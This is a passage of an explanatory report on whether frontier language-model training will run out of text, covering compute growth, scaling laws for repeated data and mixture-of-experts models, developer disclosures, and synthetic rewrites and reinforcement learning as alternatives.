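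According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. At that growth rate, the largest run would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOPs just under three years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, which still fits the 2028 date.

Growth may slow before then. Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, after which making them longer would stop making economic sense. The leading companies have also increased their compute faster than the world total has grown, which Epoch AI notes can't continue once they hold most of the supply. The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the same hundredfold increase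 takes five years, until mid-2030.

The size of the stock also depends on how strictly developers filter it. *DCLM*, the web collection used in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, starts with 280 trillion raw tokens and keeps 2.4%, or just under 7 trillion. A developer who used only that text would have to go through it about five times to fill a 33-trillion-token run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Repetition can therefore matter long before developers use up the raw text.

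### What repetition adds to the forecast

Suppose model size and training tokens grow in proportion, so that D = τN. Then

C = 6ND = 6D²/τ

and k times as much data supports k² times as much compute. (The exponent is exactly 2 only if α and β are equal.) If compute grows fivefold a year, the extra data postpones the limit by 2 ln k / ln 5 years. Doubling the data buys about ten months.

Under Muennighoff's effective-data law, repetition can multiply the unique text by at most 1 + R*. These are the ceilings for the published value of R* and for the value that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to their FineWeb runs:

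| | R* = 15.4 | R* = 7.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in effective data | 16.4× | 8.8× |
| Equivalent gain in compute | 270× | 77× |
| Gain in data beyond the 2–5× already in the 300 trillion | 3.3–8.2× | 1.8–4.4× |
| Equivalent gain in compute | 11–67× | 3–19× |
| Delay at fivefold growth a year | 1.5–2.6 years | 0.7–1.8 years |

The last three rows matter for the forecast, because applying the whole ceiling to 300 trillion tokens would count repetition twice.

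Even these gains are optimistic, since a model approaches the ceiling only after a very large number of epochs. They also measure the compute needed to match the run on new text, which is less than the compute the run uses. With R* at 7.8, 16 epochs count as 7.6 passes over new text. A model 7.6 times larger, trained for 16 epochs, uses about 122 times the compute of the original run and performs like a run on new text with 58 times the compute. Progress would slow well before the ceiling, because more than half of the compute would already be wasted.

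A law with an overfitting penalty gives a lower ceiling than the effective-data law, because the penalty grows with the number of epochs and the size of the model, and this forecast increases both. For 500 million unique tokens, excluding single passes with enormous models, the lowest loss predicted by Lovelace's four-constant law equals that of a compute-optimal run on about 3.1 billion new tokens. This is a gain of about 6 times in data and 40 times in compute, compared with 8.8 and 77 times for the effective-data law fitted to the same runs.

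Developers can also keep the text fixed and train a larger model on it. Villalobos and colleagues calculated from Hoffmann's law that this could be equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off.

### Sparse models reach the limit sooner

Under Ludziejewski's law, the best 32-expert model at 10²¹ FLOPs trains on twice as many tokens as the best dense model. If the factor of two holds at larger budgets, MoE developers will run out of text at a quarter of the compute at which developers of dense models would. That is about ten months earlier if training compute grows fivefold a year.

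The ratios of training tokens to active parameters that developers choose bring the text limit much closer. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 670 tokens per active parameter, a run would use 300 trillion tokens at about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, not much more than the estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Developers choose this ratio partly to make the finished model cheap to run. A developer short of text could instead activate more parameters per token, but the model would cost more to serve.

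Repeating data also works less well for MoEs, since the damage appears to depend on total rather than active parameters. Suppose DeepSeek-V4-Pro had made four passes over a quarter of its text. Chai and Xiong's z would be 0.58 using the model's 1.6 trillion total parameters, and their formula gives an excess loss of about 0.011 bits per byte. Using active parameters, the formula gives less than 0.001. Even the larger loss is modest, so a few epochs should do little harm at this ratio of text to parameters.

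### What developers disclose

Technical reports for open-weight models usually give parameter counts and training tokens:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share idle | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 97% | 33T | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 95% | 32T | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552B | 16B | 97% | 45T | 2,800 |
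| Nemotron 3 Super | 120.6B | 12B | 90% | 25T | 2,100 |

The figures for the third model come from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Its 45 trillion tokens include images as well as text, and its parameter count leaves out 196 billion parameters in a lookup memory that the model uses sparingly. The last row comes from *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), by the chip maker NVIDIA. The smaller and larger models in the same family also keep about 90% of their parameters idle, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). DeepSeek's models are near or slightly above the sparsest end of the range that Sarkar's team recommended for a cluster, and NVIDIA's are just below the least sparse end.

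It is harder to tell from these reports how much the training data was repeated. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens, and its two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion, which suggests about one pass overall, though some sources may have appeared more often than others. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release over 10 trillion tokens of datasets. If those were the whole corpus, Nemotron 3 Super would have trained on them up to two and a half times, but NVIDIA may also have used text it can't release. The numbers are clearer for OpenAI's older GPT-3, which made 3.4 passes over Wikipedia and less than one over its main web collection.

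The training settings also suggest little repetition. DeepSeek-V4 and Nemotron 3 Super both used a mild weight decay of 0.1, and Nemotron 3 Nano used no dropout.

DeepSeek's reports also show how quickly a scaling law's constants go out of date. The base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash performs about as well on knowledge, reasoning and coding as the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with a third of the total parameters and, by the usual estimate, less than half the training compute. DeepSeek attributes this to the model's design and better training data. A forecast that holds the constants fixed misses such improvements.

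### Tests beyond the fitted range

Scaling laws for new text have passed demanding tests. According to the model card *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the open research project Marin published a loss forecast for a dense model with 25 billion parameters before training it. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run, and the final loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Marin later did the same for an MoE with 129 billion total and 16 billion active parameters. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gives a forecast loss of 2.252. The final loss was lower, so the model did better than forecast, but the forecast was still wrong.

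Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, added a share of synthetic rewrites (existing documents reworded by a language model) to the training data. Their scaling law, fitted to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, predicted the loss of a 22-billion-parameter model at 10²² FLOPs to within 1.1%.

Tests of laws for repeated text and for sparse models have covered much smaller distances:

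| Study | What the law covers | Largest in the fit | Largest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Dense, new text | 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs | 70B, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs |
| Marin | Dense, new text | about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | 25B, 10²³ FLOPs |
| Zhao and colleagues | MoE, new text | 3.4B total | 9B total |
| Sarkar and colleagues | MoE, new text, GPU time | 79B total | 250B total |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Dense, repeated text | 8.7B | 6.4B, one pair of runs |
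| Lovelace and colleagues | Dense, repeated text | 1B (0.5B with repetition) | 5B |
| Chai and Xiong | Dense, repeated text | 361M | 2B |
| Wu and colleagues | Weight-sparse, repeated text | 960M non-zero weights | Equivalent to 7.7B dense |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 180 times as many parameters as the largest dense model in this table that was trained on repeated text. No scaling law has been fitted for MoEs trained on repeated text, and the only evidence is comparisons of models with up to 8.5 billion total parameters.

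One long extrapolation about reused text has already failed. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which fitted models of up to 600 million parameters, projected that paraphrased text would stop helping beyond 7 billion. Roberts and colleagues trained a 22-billion-parameter model with 32% rewrites, and it averaged 0.983 bits per byte on 16 text sources, compared with 1.061 for the same model trained only on natural text (lower is better). The test is imperfect because the two studies mixed rewrites into different supplies of natural text, but the model was more than three times the size at which the benefit was projected to end.

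### Choices that change the answer

Lovelace and colleagues, citing *(Mis)fitting Scaling Laws*, a 2025 survey by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer, note that the best ratio of model size to tokens varies between studies with different data and training set-ups. In their own fits, R* for FineWeb has a statistical uncertainty of about ±1, but using a different weight decay or another team's runs shifted it from 7.8 to 14 or 24. The error bar from a single set of runs is therefore a poor guide to a forecast's uncertainty.

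The penalty law is even more sensitive to its constants when extrapolated to frontier scale. For a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, which is the Chinchilla ratio, the constants for a weight decay of 0.1 predict that a second epoch lowers the data term by about 0.001 nats but adds a penalty of about 0.04, so repeating any of the text would increase the loss. With the constants for a weight decay of 1.0, the same formula puts the best number of epochs between five and six.

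The difference comes mostly from the exponent γ on unique tokens, which is 0.64 in the first fit and 1.04 in the second. Growing model and dataset together raises the penalty in the first fit and hardly changes it in the second. Neither result is usable as a forecast, because the largest dataset in the repeated runs had 800 million tokens, 125,000 times fewer than in the forecast. Muennighoff's largest experiment gives some reason to doubt the first fit, which is the more pessimistic. For an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, that fit predicts a penalty of about 0.04 nats, but the measured increase in loss was about 0.01. The error may come from both the difference in scale and the two teams' different training recipes.

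Another weakness of MoE laws is that the best training settings change with the number and size of experts. Developers of dense models commonly use a method called μP, which rescales the learning rate and the size of the initial weights so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a large one. *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Vankadara, Haas and colleagues, 2026) derives the equivalent rules for MoEs that grow with wider experts, more experts, or both.

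When the number of experts grew, the μP rules did not reliably transfer the learning rate, and larger models did not always perform better. The team traced the problem to signals in the expert layers that shrink or grow with scale, and corrected it by changing the experts' initial weights. With more experts of fixed width, for example, the initial output weights have to be larger, while with more and wider experts, all the experts should start with identical weights. Under the corrected rules, performance again improved steadily with model size in small image classifiers and in language models of up to 2.5 billion parameters.

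If a scaling study doesn't adjust its settings in this way, its larger MoEs may be worse trained than its smaller ones. The fitted law would then understate the value of adding experts, and the error would grow as the law is extrapolated further. Ludziejewski's team and Tian's team reduced this risk by fitting a rule for the learning rate before fitting their laws.

### From loss to performance on tasks

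Forecasting a model's abilities from its predicted loss takes a further step. Below about 10²¹ FLOPs, Marin's models scored near chance on benchmarks, even as the probability they gave to correct answers improved smoothly. The team therefore uses a scaling law to predict these probabilities, then uses a curve fitted to other developers' models to convert them into accuracy on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. This conversion assumes that the relationship between probability and accuracy will be the same for future models as for existing ones.

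Loss on general text can also be a misleading guide to performance on specific tasks. When Lovelace and colleagues trained on 250 million unique tokens with mild weight decay, increasing compute from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs barely lowered held-out loss but raised the average loss on 19 language tasks from 1.46 to 1.52 bits per byte. With strong weight decay, both measures improved. Gao's runs showed the opposite mismatch, so the number of epochs that minimises held-out loss can be too high or too low for the tasks.

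The best mixture of training text also depends on which text the loss is measured on. In the 10²²-FLOP runs by Roberts and colleagues, 32% rewrites gave the lowest average loss on general text. For mathematics and code, their law predicts that training on rewrites alone is best, and doing so cut the loss from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte for mathematics and from 1.04 to 0.53 for code. The rewriting model had learned from better code and mathematics than the web pages contained.

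### Why a text limit need not limit capability

Villalobos and colleagues wrote in 2024 that synthetic data had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Text rewritten by models has since become a standard part of training corpora, and it can help models learn more from a fixed amount of original text. Roberts and colleagues trained models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters with only 5 billion tokens of natural text. For each size, they trained a model on that text, used a small set of examples to teach it to rewrite documents, and had it rewrite the whole corpus. At every size, a new model trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites beat the best model trained on repeated originals.

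Reading a document and writing a new version takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter of the rewriting model for each token, compared with 6 for training on it. Under the scaling law for rewritten data, which includes this compute, the optimal share of rewrites still grows with the compute budget. The largest test of the law with limited text used a model with 3 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what rewriting would add to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

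Reinforcement learning also uses compute without using up text. After pretraining, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes building automated pipelines to generate tasks and their software environments, then increasing the number of tasks and attempts. It reports substantive changes to the data pipeline at this stage but no new training algorithm. None of the scaling laws for pretraining text includes this source of improvement.
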